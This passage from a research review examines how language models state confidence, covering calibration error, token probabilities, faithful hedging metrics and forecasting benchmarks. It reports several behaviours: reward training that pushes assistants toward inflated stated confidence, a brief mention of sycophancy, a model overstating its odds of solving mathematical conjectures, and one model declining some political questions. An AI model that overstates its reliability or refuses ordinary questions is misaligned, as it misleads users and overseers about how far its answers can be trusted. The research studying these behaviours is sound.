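Post-training added 13.1 points to the expected calibration error (ECE), and the chat format added another 2.7. The models gave more correct answers at each step, but their probabilities became less reliable. The increase in ECE varied widely between models, from 0.057 to 0.109 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.062 to 0.421 for the smallest Gemma.

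The design treats everything the developers did after pretraining as one block, so it can't show which part harmed calibration. The comparison of three Mistral versions in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* suggests it was preference training, and two papers propose mechanisms. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the problem to "preference collapse", in which preference training teaches a model to favour certain replies too strongly. This carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model concentrates its probability on one option whether or not it is correct.

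In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for a cause of the overconfidence that assistants express. They took pairs of identical replies and appended a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the copy with the higher confidence score, even when human judges had rejected the reply. A model trained against such a reward model learns to state high confidence. This is consistent with their finding that models mostly stated high scores after RLHF but used more of the scale before it.

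They tried two repairs, and both lowered the ECE. One gives the reward model extra training on pairs in which the better reply should carry high confidence and the worse reply low confidence. The other changes the reward directly, by adding

2 × (reward − average reward) × (stated confidence − 0.5)

with confidence rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This is an improvement on a grader that always prefers confidence, but it isn't a proper scoring rule. The bonus is a straight line in the stated confidence, so a model that expects even a slightly above-average reward gains most by claiming to be certain.

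### The same answer in the assistant's own turn

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether an assistant's confidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. They placed an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message and asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. On MMLU, they did this for all four options of every question. The models were more confident when the answer was in the assistant's turn. The next table shows the average difference in percentage points for the six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

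| How the tester obtains the confidence | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 | 7.6 |
| A stated percentage | 18.1 | 11.2 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 22.2 |

They call this an ownership bias. Its size varied by model: for stated percentages, it was 1.5 points in the large Llama and 35 points in the larger Qwen. Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users, should have produced the opposite bias, in favour of the user's answers.

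An answer counts as the model's "own" here because of its position in the text. The researchers inserted the answers, and the model would never have chosen most of them. The prompts printed in the paper also ask about "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other, so some of the gap may come from the wording. A separate experiment makes it more plausible that attribution matters. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) showed a model its earlier answer and let the model change it. The model tended to keep the answer, but this bias vanished when the prompt attributed the same answer to another model.

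Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the assistant's answer as the user's before asking for confidence. This reduced the average ECE for stated percentages from 0.61 to 0.43. But only one in four of the MMLU options is correct, and the models' average confidence in an option was far above 25% whether it was presented as the assistant's answer or the user's. Almost anything that lowers confidence improves calibration in such a test. The answers an assistant actually chooses are right about 73% of the time on these questions, so the method may help less with them or even make the assistant underconfident. However, it also improved average calibration on mathematics problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without options.

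The result affects how to read statements such as "I am 80% sure". If the 80% were purely an estimate that a claim is true, such as that a bridge opened in 1931, moving the claim from the assistant's turn to the user's should hardly change it, because the question and answer stay the same. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues interpret the extra confidence in the assistant's turn as a kind of self-consistency, as if the model inferred that it would not have given an answer it doubted. This is somewhat reasonable in ordinary use, since a chosen answer is more often right than an arbitrary one. But it means the number partly reflects the fact that the assistant gave the answer. An overseer who wants an assessment of the claim alone should ask about it without presenting it as the assistant's.

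### The same answer after a different prompt

Not every study finds that post-training harms calibration. Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They found that post-trained Qwen3 models had lower ECE and higher AUROC than their base versions, for both token probabilities and stated confidence. Yet in Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' tests, the smaller Qwen3 model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24 after post-training.

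The two papers use "token confidence" for different measurements. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues use the probability of one letter, while Tao and colleagues use the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, which also includes a short explanation. If a reply has 19 routine tokens with probability 0.99 and one decisive token with probability 0.5, its geometric mean is about 0.96, which barely reflects the uncertainty about the decisive token.

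Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, show that even the probability of a fixed answer has no single value. They used five open assistants with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions, which makes 20 combinations. The experiment had three steps:

1. Each model received a prompt that asked for a short guess and the probability that the guess was correct. The researchers recorded the answer and the stated confidence, and marked the answer as right or wrong.
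2. They put this same answer after other prompts and computed the probability that the model would give to its tokens there. The score was the geometric mean over the tokens of the answer alone.
3. They compared the token scores with the stated confidence. The answers, the stated numbers and the marks never changed.

After a bare question, the mean token score was 0.149. After the original prompt, it was 0.732.

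| Score for the same answers | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token score after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |

The two token scores have almost the same average ECE, but their errors are mostly in opposite directions. The models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question and overconfident in all 20 after the original prompt. The original prompt also raised AUROC, which shows that it changed the ranking of the answers as well as the scale of the scores. On average, stated confidence ranked answers better than the token score from the bare question, but worse than the token score from the original prompt. Whether stated confidence or the token score had the better AUROC depended on the prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only switches clear enough to exclude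 chance. The count for ECE was also 8.

Kim and Kang then added the parts of the original prompt one at a time. Most of the change came from the instruction to give only a short guess. When the reply began with "Answer:", this instruction raised the mean token score from 0.185 to 0.562 and the AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722. This is probably because the token score mixes uncertainty about the answer with uncertainty about the form of the reply. Suppose an assistant replies with only a year 20% of the time when a question comes without instructions, and 90% of those replies give 1931. The probability that the reply consists of "1931" is then 18%. An instruction to give only the year would raise it to about 90%, even though the model has no more information about the bridge. If the chance of a year-only reply varies between questions, that variation also distorts how the scores rank answers.

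Recalibration doesn't remove this dependence on the prompt. Kim and Kang learned a correction that maps token scores to accuracy for one prompt, then applied it to scores from the other. The average Brier score was about 0.32 in both directions, compared with 0.17 and 0.20 when the correction was learned on the same prompt the scores came from. That is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time.

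The effect was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but weaker in base models. It was also small for four of the five assistants when they chose among lettered options, which gives some reassurance about the older multiple-choice results. Kim and Kang did not test closed models, long answers or models that reason before they answer.

### What a report of token confidence has to specify

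A sentence such as "the model's token confidence was 73%" is therefore incomplete. Whoever reports the figure also has to state the exact string whose probability was computed, whether the model produced that string, and the full text before the answer, including the chat format and the point at which the answer begins. Saying that the prompt did not ask for confidence isn't enough, because that describes both a plain question and a request for a short guess, and the two led to different conclusions. The report also has to give the rules for combining several tokens and for marking answers as correct.

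Published comparisons don't always give the preceding text in full. Kim and Kang examined 15 methods from 12 studies and could find the full text for 11 of them. By their reconstruction, six methods included a request for confidence in the prompt and nine didn't. This difference may partly explain disagreements in the literature about whether assistants "know more than they say".

No prompt gives a neutral measure of what the model believes. Kim and Kang recommend choosing the prompt based on how the score will be used. If a system has to decide whether to show its own answer, the natural choice is the prompt that produced it. A threshold set that way won't apply to answers from other sources, because the model gives an answer a higher probability in the context where it generated it.

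### The case for using them anyway

Token probabilities take little extra computation because the model produces them as it writes, whereas measuring answer agreement requires many replies to the same question. A token score can also take any value between 0 and 1, while the assistants that Leng and colleagues studied clustered their stated scores near the top of the scale, which makes sound answers hard to tell from shaky ones. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the token score from the original prompt ranked answers better than the stated numbers did.

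Token probabilities also have the advantage of being hard to fake through wording alone. A developer can train an assistant to write "I'm certain" more often without necessarily raising the probability of the date itself. A gap between confident words and a low token probability can therefore be a useful warning. This protection is limited, because reward training also changes token probabilities directly, and the prompt can change them a lot without any change in the model.

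However, across their 80 models, Tao and colleagues found that hedging words in the reply, scored by a separate model, gave better calibration and ranking than token probabilities. An outside overseer also can't use probabilities that a provider keeps private. And when an assistant reasons in writing before it answers, it may settle on 1931 before giving "1931" as its final answer. The probability of that final "1931" will then be close to 100%, however doubtful the reasoning was, because the model is only repeating what it has just written.

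Token scores are most defensible for ranking answers within one application, as long as the prompt, format and model stay the same. The operator can mark a sample of answers as right or wrong and use it to choose a score threshold, without assuming that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right. The operator has to set the threshold again after the prompt changes or the model is trained further.

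## Agreement with the model's own repeated answers

Unlike token scores, answer agreement doesn't depend on the exact wording of a reply. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* used agreement as a score and compared it with an answer key, but agreement can also be what stated confidence is calibrated against. By this standard, an assistant that says it is 90% sure the bridge opened in 1931 should give 1931 in 90% of further replies to the same question, whatever the true year is. The reference class is the set of replies the model might give to that one question.

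*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) turns this idea into a measurable property called faithful uncertainty. If a model is equally likely to give two contradictory answers, it should not state one flatly and omit the other.

### How to measure faithfulness

The measurement has four steps, and a second language model usually does the judging:

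1. Split the reply into separate assertions.
2. Rate the decisiveness of each assertion, which is the probability a reader would give it judging by the wording alone. "I think" lowers the rating.
3. Put the same question to the model again, typically 20 times, and count the replies that contradict each assertion.
4. Compare each assertion's decisiveness with its agreement, and average the gaps.

For an assertion A and k further replies, the model's confidence is

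conf(A) = 1 − (number of replies that contradict A) / k

and for a reply with n assertions,

faithfulness = 1 − (1 / n) × Σ |dec(Aᵢ) − conf(Aᵢ)|

where dec(Aᵢ) is the decisiveness of assertion i. A score of 1 means that every assertion sounds exactly as firm as the model's agreement warrants.

Suppose an assistant replies that the bridge opened in 1931, that it probably cost £90,000, and that it may have replaced a ferry.

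| Assertion | Decisiveness | Contradicting replies (of 20) | Confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opened in 1931 | 1.00 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probably cost £90,000 | 0.70 | 12 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| May have replaced a ferry | 0.50 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The average gap is 0.28, so the faithfulness is 0.72. "Probably" is too weak a hedge for a price that changes from reply to reply, and "may" is unnecessary for a claim the model hardly ever contradicts.

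The ferry example also shows how much the result depends on the counting rule. If 15 of the 20 replies don't mention a ferry, the formula counts all 15 as agreeing. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts each as half a contradiction instead, which would reduce the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.575 and almost close the gap. The decisiveness score also depends on the method used. When Liu and colleagues compared rating methods with human judgements of hedged answers, the correlation was only 0.21 for the 2024 method and 0.67 for their own.

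Average faithfulness is a poor way to compare models, because a model that always sounds certain scores well if it usually gives the same answer when asked again. If its average agreement were 0.8, it would score 0.8. The usual metric, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), therefore sorts replies into ten bins by the model's confidence, averages faithfulness within each bin, and weights the bins equally. A model that always sounds certain then scores about 0.5.

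A cMFG above 0.5 is not enough to show that a model's hedges follow its uncertainty. Researchers treat 0.5 as the score of a model whose wording is unrelated to its confidence, but some strategies that ignore confidence score higher. A model that sounded exactly 50% sure of everything would have an average gap of only 0.25, and so a cMFG of 0.75. One also has to check that the model hedges more where its repeated answers agree less.

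### What models score

In 2024, Yona and colleagues tested Gemini and GPT models on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, and on real search queries. Without special instructions, the models did not hedge at all, and cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. An instruction to hedge uncertain answers raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Even then, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence.

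Liu and colleagues extended the test to 16 models and ten sets of questions. Average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 without instructions, and from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best of several simple prompts for each set. Their method, MetaFaith, has one language model write instructions for another. In the most successful version, the instructions describe the model as good at sensing its own uncertainty and supply examples of hedging language. To see which part mattered, they also tried instructions with the hedging language alone. The table gives average cMFG on PopQA with instructions that GPT-4o wrote.

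| Model | Simple request to hedge | Hedging language only | Full MetaFaith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

Liu and colleagues call the description of self-awareness crucial. It helped every model, but the hedging language alone accounted for about half of the gain for Gemini and most of it for the others. Across all ten sets of questions, MetaFaith largely preserved accuracy, and human annotators preferred its replies to those from the simple request 83% of the time. No score in the table exceeds 0.75, which a model could get by sounding half sure of everything, so part of the improvement may come from more hedging in general.

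The same paper reports that methods for matching confidence to accuracy can damage faithfulness. With two of them, cMFG fell from between 0.51 and 0.62 to between 0.10 and 0.29. A drop is plausible, since the two standards can require different wording, but this one is suspiciously large. A cMFG of 0.10 implies an average gap of 0.90, which would be hard to produce even on purpose. Bins with few or no replies may explain some of the drop.

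All these scores depend on how people read hedges, which is a separate problem. A model might use "perhaps" unlike any human writer but still use it consistently, so a reader could learn how much confidence the word indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested for this consistency in 13 models on 11 sets of questions. They measured each model's confidence by resampling and averaged it over the sentences containing each hedge. They then checked how well that average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge.

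The typical error was 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model, when the average came from the same set of questions, and 0.12 to 0.29 when it came from a different set. Much of the apparent stability in the order of the hedges across sets came from sentences with no hedge. Excluding those sentences lowered the rank correlation from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The presence of a hedge is therefore more informative than the choice between "probably" and "possibly".

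Liu and Cohan also gave four of the models a MetaFaith-style instruction, and each model's choice of hedge became a weaker indicator of its confidence in the answer. This fits the suspicion that such instructions partly make models more cautious about all answers equally, rather than about the least certain ones.

Agreement is harder to measure in models that reason at length before answering, because two attempts at a problem may take different routes, leaving it unclear which steps to compare. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) kept the question and all earlier steps fixed, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original next step. They also computed confidence from token probabilities and from the model's internal activations.

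Two models studied in detail scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on a modified metric, cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence a model uses. These scores aren't comparable with ordinary cMFG scores. For example, a model whose confidence always lay between 0.8 and 1 would score 0.9 on cMFG* by sounding certain every time.

After Llama-3.1-8B was trained on long reasoning examples, its average decisiveness on graduate-level questions fell from 0.80 to 0.46, even though its confidence rose slightly by both the token and the activation measures. The trained model wrote more hesitations and self-corrections. MetaFaith-style instructions barely changed cMFG* in the reasoning models. The three confidence measures also gave different results for the same text. Across whole reasoning traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token measure but only 0.10 with resampling.

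### The argument for a standard without an answer key

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, say current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7 on cMFG and argue that developers should make faithful uncertainty a goal. A model can't withhold all its errors without also withholding many correct answers, because its confidence doesn't separate the two well enough. They therefore propose to count only confident errors as hallucinations and to treat a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the user to consider.

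This standard is appealing partly because it can be checked for a single answer. If a model gives a bridge's opening date with 80% confidence, another hundred replies to the same question can show whether about 80% of them agree with that date. Looking up the date would show only whether the answer was correct, which can't settle whether 80% was the right confidence. The precision of the check depends on the number of replies. With 20 replies and a true agreement rate of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

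The check also doesn't require anyone to know the answer. From this, Yona and colleagues infer that faithfulness is feasible, while perfect accuracy is not. No finite model can store every fact, but its parameters already contain the information about what it would say. A model that gives the same answer 60% of the time only has to detect that rate and put it into words, without knowing whether the rate corresponds to the truth.

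This is convincing for a system that is allowed to sample several answers. A developer could generate 20 replies behind the scenes and report the percentage that agree, using about 20 times the compute. It is less clear that a model can estimate that percentage while writing a single reply, because it would have to predict its own answers, which is hardest when they depend on step-by-step reasoning.

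The 2026 paper names two obstacles to training for faithfulness. First, the right hedge depends on what the model currently knows, so a fixed set of examples goes out of date during training. Teaching a model to write "I'm not sure" about a fact it has since learned teaches it an unfaithful hedge. Second, developers risk rewarding hedges that sound like self-knowledge but don't reflect it, for instance if the model learns to hedge whenever a question mentions an obscure name.

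Post-training raises a more basic problem, which is that a model can meet the standard just by giving more consistent answers. If reward training turns a 60% to 40% split between 1931 and 1932 into 1931 every time, "I'm certain it was 1931" becomes a faithful reply, although the assistant has learned nothing more about the bridge. Yona and colleagues recognize this conflict. They suggest that the base model often best captures the limits of a model's knowledge, and call for training methods that preserve the base model's uncertainty. But following this advice changes the standard, because the assistant's words would then have to match the base model's repeated answers instead of the assistant's own.

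### The same falsehood 98 times in 100

Suppose an assistant has picked up the guidebook's misprint of 1931 for 1932 and gives 1931 in 98 of 100 replies. If it says it is 50% sure, because only half of its claims about local history are true, its faithfulness is 0.52. If it says it is 98% sure, its faithfulness is perfect, even though that reply would mislead the user more.

Yona and colleagues call errors that a model makes with genuine confidence "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them. They argue that a faithful assistant would still be useful, just as a doctor who separates firm diagnoses from hypotheses is useful despite sometimes being wrong about the firm ones.

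The reply is fair about honesty, since nobody can report a doubt they don't have. The assistant also can't correct the year without new information. But its confidence can change without anyone teaching it the year. A developer who finds that half of the assistant's local history claims are false can make it say 50% about such claims, however consistently it repeats them. This change would warn users about the bridge but would count as a loss of faithfulness.

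The paper's own argument that hedging is useful also depends on whether the answers are true. It says that when a model has 60% confidence in each of a group of answers, hedging preserves the 60% that are correct, which refusing would discard. The paper states that this holds only if the model's confidence is calibrated to the truth. An evaluator can therefore measure faithfulness without an answer key, but needs one to tell whether a faithful "60%" is worth acting on.

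Semantic entropy, a widely used method for detecting errors, shares the blind spot. It groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(k) × ln p(k), over all groups k

where p(k) is the share of answers in group k. An even split between 1931 and 1932 gives 0.69, a split of 90 to 10 gives 0.33, and a split of 98 to 2 gives 0.10. Low entropy suggests a reliable answer, so the repeated falsehood would pass as one of the safest. According to Yona and colleagues, the developers of the method, Farquhar and colleagues, obtained an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of models and tasks. Disagreement does expose many errors, then, but not the consistent ones. The measure also describes the question and not a particular answer. If the assistant happens to reply 1932, the entropy is still 0.10, although it would almost never say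 so again.

### Coherence across rival answers

A model can consistently give one answer and still accept conflicting answers when asked about them. In an example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin's *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025), a model that doesn't know who Kang Ji-hwan is may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true and the percentages total more than 100%, so we can tell that at least one is too high without knowing his birth year. Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute the excess to suggestibility, meaning that a model is more likely to accept a claim simply because it appears in the prompt.

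Their method, DiNCo, has the model generate rival answers, asks for its confidence in each one separately, and divides the original confidence by the total:

rescaled confidence = conf(A) / max(1, conf(A) + Σ wᵢ × conf(Rᵢ))

Here the Rᵢ are the rivals. The weight wᵢ is lower if Rᵢ duplicates another rival or doesn't contradict A, as judged by a separate model that compares the meanings of sentences. Because of the maximum, the method never raises a confidence when the total is below 1. DiNCo then averages the rescaled confidence and the answer agreement.

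For example, an assistant might give 80% to 1931, 60% to 1932 and 20% to 1930, with full weight on both rivals. The total is 160%, so the rescaled confidence in 1931 is 50%. If the assistant also gives 1931 in 90% of its replies, DiNCo returns 70%.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B on 1,000 trivia questions. P(True) here uses the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" instead of those of two letters.

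| Method | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.817 |
| Answer agreement | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.785 |
| Rescaled P(True) | 0.171 | 0.190 | 0.853 |
| DiNCo | 0.097 | 0.155 | 0.879 |

With five rivals and five sampled answers, DiNCo outperformed answer agreement based on 100 samples, so the rivals supply information that more repetition doesn't. But for the smallest model in the study, the rescaled confidence alone had a lower ECE than DiNCo, and for GPT-4.1 on harder questions, the plain probability of the answer string had a slightly higher AUROC.

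In the bridge example, the method would catch the repeated falsehood if the assistant also accepted 1932 when asked about it separately. This may happen fairly often, since Wang and Stengel-Eskin's model had, on average, higher total confidence across rival answers for questions it got wrong. But an assistant that has thoroughly learned the guidebook's error will give 1931 every time and reject every other year. Its answers are then stable and coherent, so only outside evidence can reveal the mistake.

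### Is there a degree of belief to be faithful to?

"Faithful" suggests that the assistant has an inner degree of belief, which its words may or may not match. Keeling and Street (2024) examine this assumption in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*. They use the philosophical term "credence" for a degree of confidence in a proposition, understood as a mental state that helps explain behaviour. They argue that researchers who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally, that such credences may well exist but the evidence is inconclusive, and that even if they do exist, current methods may fail to measure them.

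To support the claim about meaning, Keeling and Street point to researchers who want models to be honest. These researchers distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that merely imitates a well-calibrated person, and the distinction makes little sense unless the model has a confidence to report. Keeling and Street acknowledge that not everyone talks this way. Wang and Stengel-Eskin, for example, say they use "believes" as shorthand for an ability to produce the kind of language a person with that belief would produce.

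The argument that models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences might best explain what models can do. Researchers can train a small network, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true. The probe does better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth. Keeling and Street reply that a state can carry such information without being a belief. A desire would also carry it if the model tended to desire true things. The result also doesn't show that the model represents degrees of confidence.

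Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that a base model's internal states are not beliefs. A belief, unlike something imagined, is defective if it is false, but a base model's states succeed whenever they help to predict text, even by misrepresenting the world. Training that rewards truthful replies can give the states a new purpose, so a post-trained model can come to have beliefs. They would measure the strength of these beliefs by next-token probabilities.

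That last step is hard to accept for these models, because it would mean that a model acquires beliefs at the same stage of training that makes its probabilities least reliable as measures of how strong those beliefs are.

Keeling and Street's doubts about measurement apply most directly to answer agreement. They describe a model that names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 of 100 trials, from which researchers would infer a credence of about 95%. But if the credence is in the model, it can't change with the user's settings, and the count does change with the temperature (the T in temperature scaling), which the user sets. Two one-token answers that split 90% to 10% at a temperature of 1 split about 99% to 1% at 0.5 and 75% to 25% at 2. Some sampling methods also discard unlikely tokens, which makes any model look more consistent.

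As a partial solution, Keeling and Street suggest sampling at the temperature used in training, usually 1, and discarding nothing. Published measurements don't always follow this rule. For *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues generated repeated replies with beam search, which looks for highly probable strings instead of drawing at random. Keeling and Street also say that, even with the right settings, nobody has explained why the spread of a model's answers should reveal its credence.

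Token probabilities do worse in their analysis. One could add up the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and other affirmative replies and divide by the total for affirmative and negative replies. But a model may put, say, 70% on "yes" and 12% on "probably", which expresses a different attitude, and there is no obvious way to combine the two. Rewording the question also changes the probabilities.

Later experiments partly support these doubts. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate was also the one it rated most likely to be correct for only 592 of 1,000 questions. If the model had a single degree of belief in each answer, at least one of the two methods often failed to measure it. Gani and colleagues similarly suggest that a model may have no single uncertainty signal independent of the method used to estimate it.

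A reader can still take "I'm 90% sure" as a forecast that the assistant would give the same answer in nine of ten further replies to the same wording of the question, at a stated temperature. This forecast can be tested whether or not the model believes anything. But calling a false answer an "honest mistake" assumes not only that the model would repeat the answer but also that it believes it.

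## The truth of the claim

Someone who asks when a bridge opened usually cares more about whether the answer is right than whether the assistant would repeat it. By that standard, "80% sure" is correct if 80% of the claims the assistant makes with that confidence are true. The target event is the truth of the claim, and the reference class is all claims the assistant states at 80%.

This standard can expose the misprinted 1931, which repeated sampling can't. But it requires someone to find out what is true. Researchers do this with answer keys, events that resolve after the forecast, and quantities whose frequencies are on record.

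### Answer keys

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 four-option questions, three times each. Every reply had to include a letter and the probability, from 0 to 100, that the letter was right. The questions cover physical puzzles, calculations, exact words from well-known books, and "unknowable" facts, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The first author wrote them all, and the team keeps them private so that they don't end up in training data.

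The benchmark ranks models by Brier score. Its baseline is a guesser who picks a letter at random and always states 25% confidence, for a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both at 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, at 0.367, and five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser.

That last result sounds more damning than it is. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard way of splitting the Brier score that explains why:

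Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the observed share of correct claims. Resolution measures how far the share of correct claims varies between confidence levels, and is subtracted as a reward for discrimination. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy). For the ten imaginary claims in the first section, the sum is 0.025 − 0.040 + 0.240 = 0.225.

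The guesser's score of 0.1875 is all uncertainty. A model that is right 67% of the time has an uncertainty of 0.22, so it would score worse than the guesser even if it always stated 67% confidence and was perfectly calibrated. A fairer baseline for each model is its own uncertainty, the score it would get by always stating its overall accuracy as its confidence. The last column of the table gives this figure, calculated from the published accuracies.

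| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if it always stated its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
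| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored worse than the guesser, but its stated confidence was more informative than a fixed number. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no more informative than a fixed number, and Flash-Lite would have scored much better by stating the same confidence every time.

The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. The paper calls Claude Opus 4.6 the best calibrated because it had the lowest Brier score, but the two models' scores differ by less than 0.001, far less than either model's score varied between runs. The last column supports the finding better. Opus 4.6 improved on a constant confidence by 0.079 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 0.040, so more of Gemini's good score came from its accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6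 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are a clearer example, since they were nearly equal in accuracy but one had twice the ECE of the other.

The human volunteer had the lowest ECE, but this was one person, with internet access and a minute per question. On the "unknowable" questions, the better models gave 25% confidence, as they should for a pure guess, but were right far more than a quarter of the time. Presumably some of the options were more plausible than others, so the questions were not quite unknowable.

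An answer key lets evaluators check many claims quickly, but only on questions that someone has already answered. Unless the key is private, the model may have seen it in training. If it has, its confidence on those questions is weak evidence of how it will do on new ones.

### Events that resolve later

A model can't have memorized the outcome of an event that came after its training data. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) uses 287 yes-or-no questions posed as of 1 July 2026, which is later than the training data of every model tested. One question asks whether the first official estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. Each question includes the source that will determine its answer.

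The researchers ran the test after the events had resolved, so they had to keep the models from looking up the outcomes. The models could search news pages captured before 1 July and the live web, where a separate model withheld any page with later information. This screening model was given neither the question nor the outcome. Without search, the best model did only slightly better than a constant forecast of 50%, which suggests that none of the models had learned the outcomes in training.

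With search, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of roughly 0.17 and 0.18. But Astra's ECE was 0.058 and that of Opus 5.5 was 0.110. Astra's figure is about as low as this test can measure. If 287 forecasts fall evenly into ten bins, chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated forecaster an ECE of about 0.06. The figure for Opus 5.5 is harder to put down to chance. (Astra declined some political questions, so the two models' figures don't cover exactly the same set.)

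On about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. In one case, every published forecast had overestimated a film's opening weekend, and the models followed the forecasts. As with the copied misprint, the sources agreed with one another and were wrong.

Raw Brier scores for forecasts need a baseline too. Li and colleagues asked six models, without search, 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On the later half of the questions, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192. Always forecasting 50% would have scored a much worse 0.25, but always forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" would have scored 0.216.

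Models do much better when they can search. Wang and colleagues found that the leading models roughly matched the market on 54 of their questions that also had a Polymarket price. According to *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, though the comparison relies on human forecasts from 2024. Such rankings reward calibration and discrimination together, so they don't show whether events to which a system gives an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time.

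An assistant can also forecast its own success. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then worked on them for about three weeks. No answer key existed, so the researchers relied on Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. They removed 13 problems that were already solved or badly stated, leaving 87.

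The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only 9 of the 87 problems, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351. It solved 5% of the problems it rated between 50% and 69%, 18% of those it rated between 70% and 79%, and 3 of the 8 it rated between 80% and 89%. The AUROC was 0.714, so the stated probabilities helped distinguish the problems it solved from those it didn't, even though they were far too high.

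Part of this gap probably comes from how the list was made. A model that picks the problems it is most confident about will pick many that it has misjudged. Problems also counted as solved only if they were solved within one particular effort, and a longer one might have solved more.

Recent models are not always overconfident. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were underconfident when judging scientific claims in light of evidence. They could tell supported claims from unsupported ones better than chance, but gave probabilities so low that answering 50% every time would have produced a better Brier score.

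### Quantities with a known frequency

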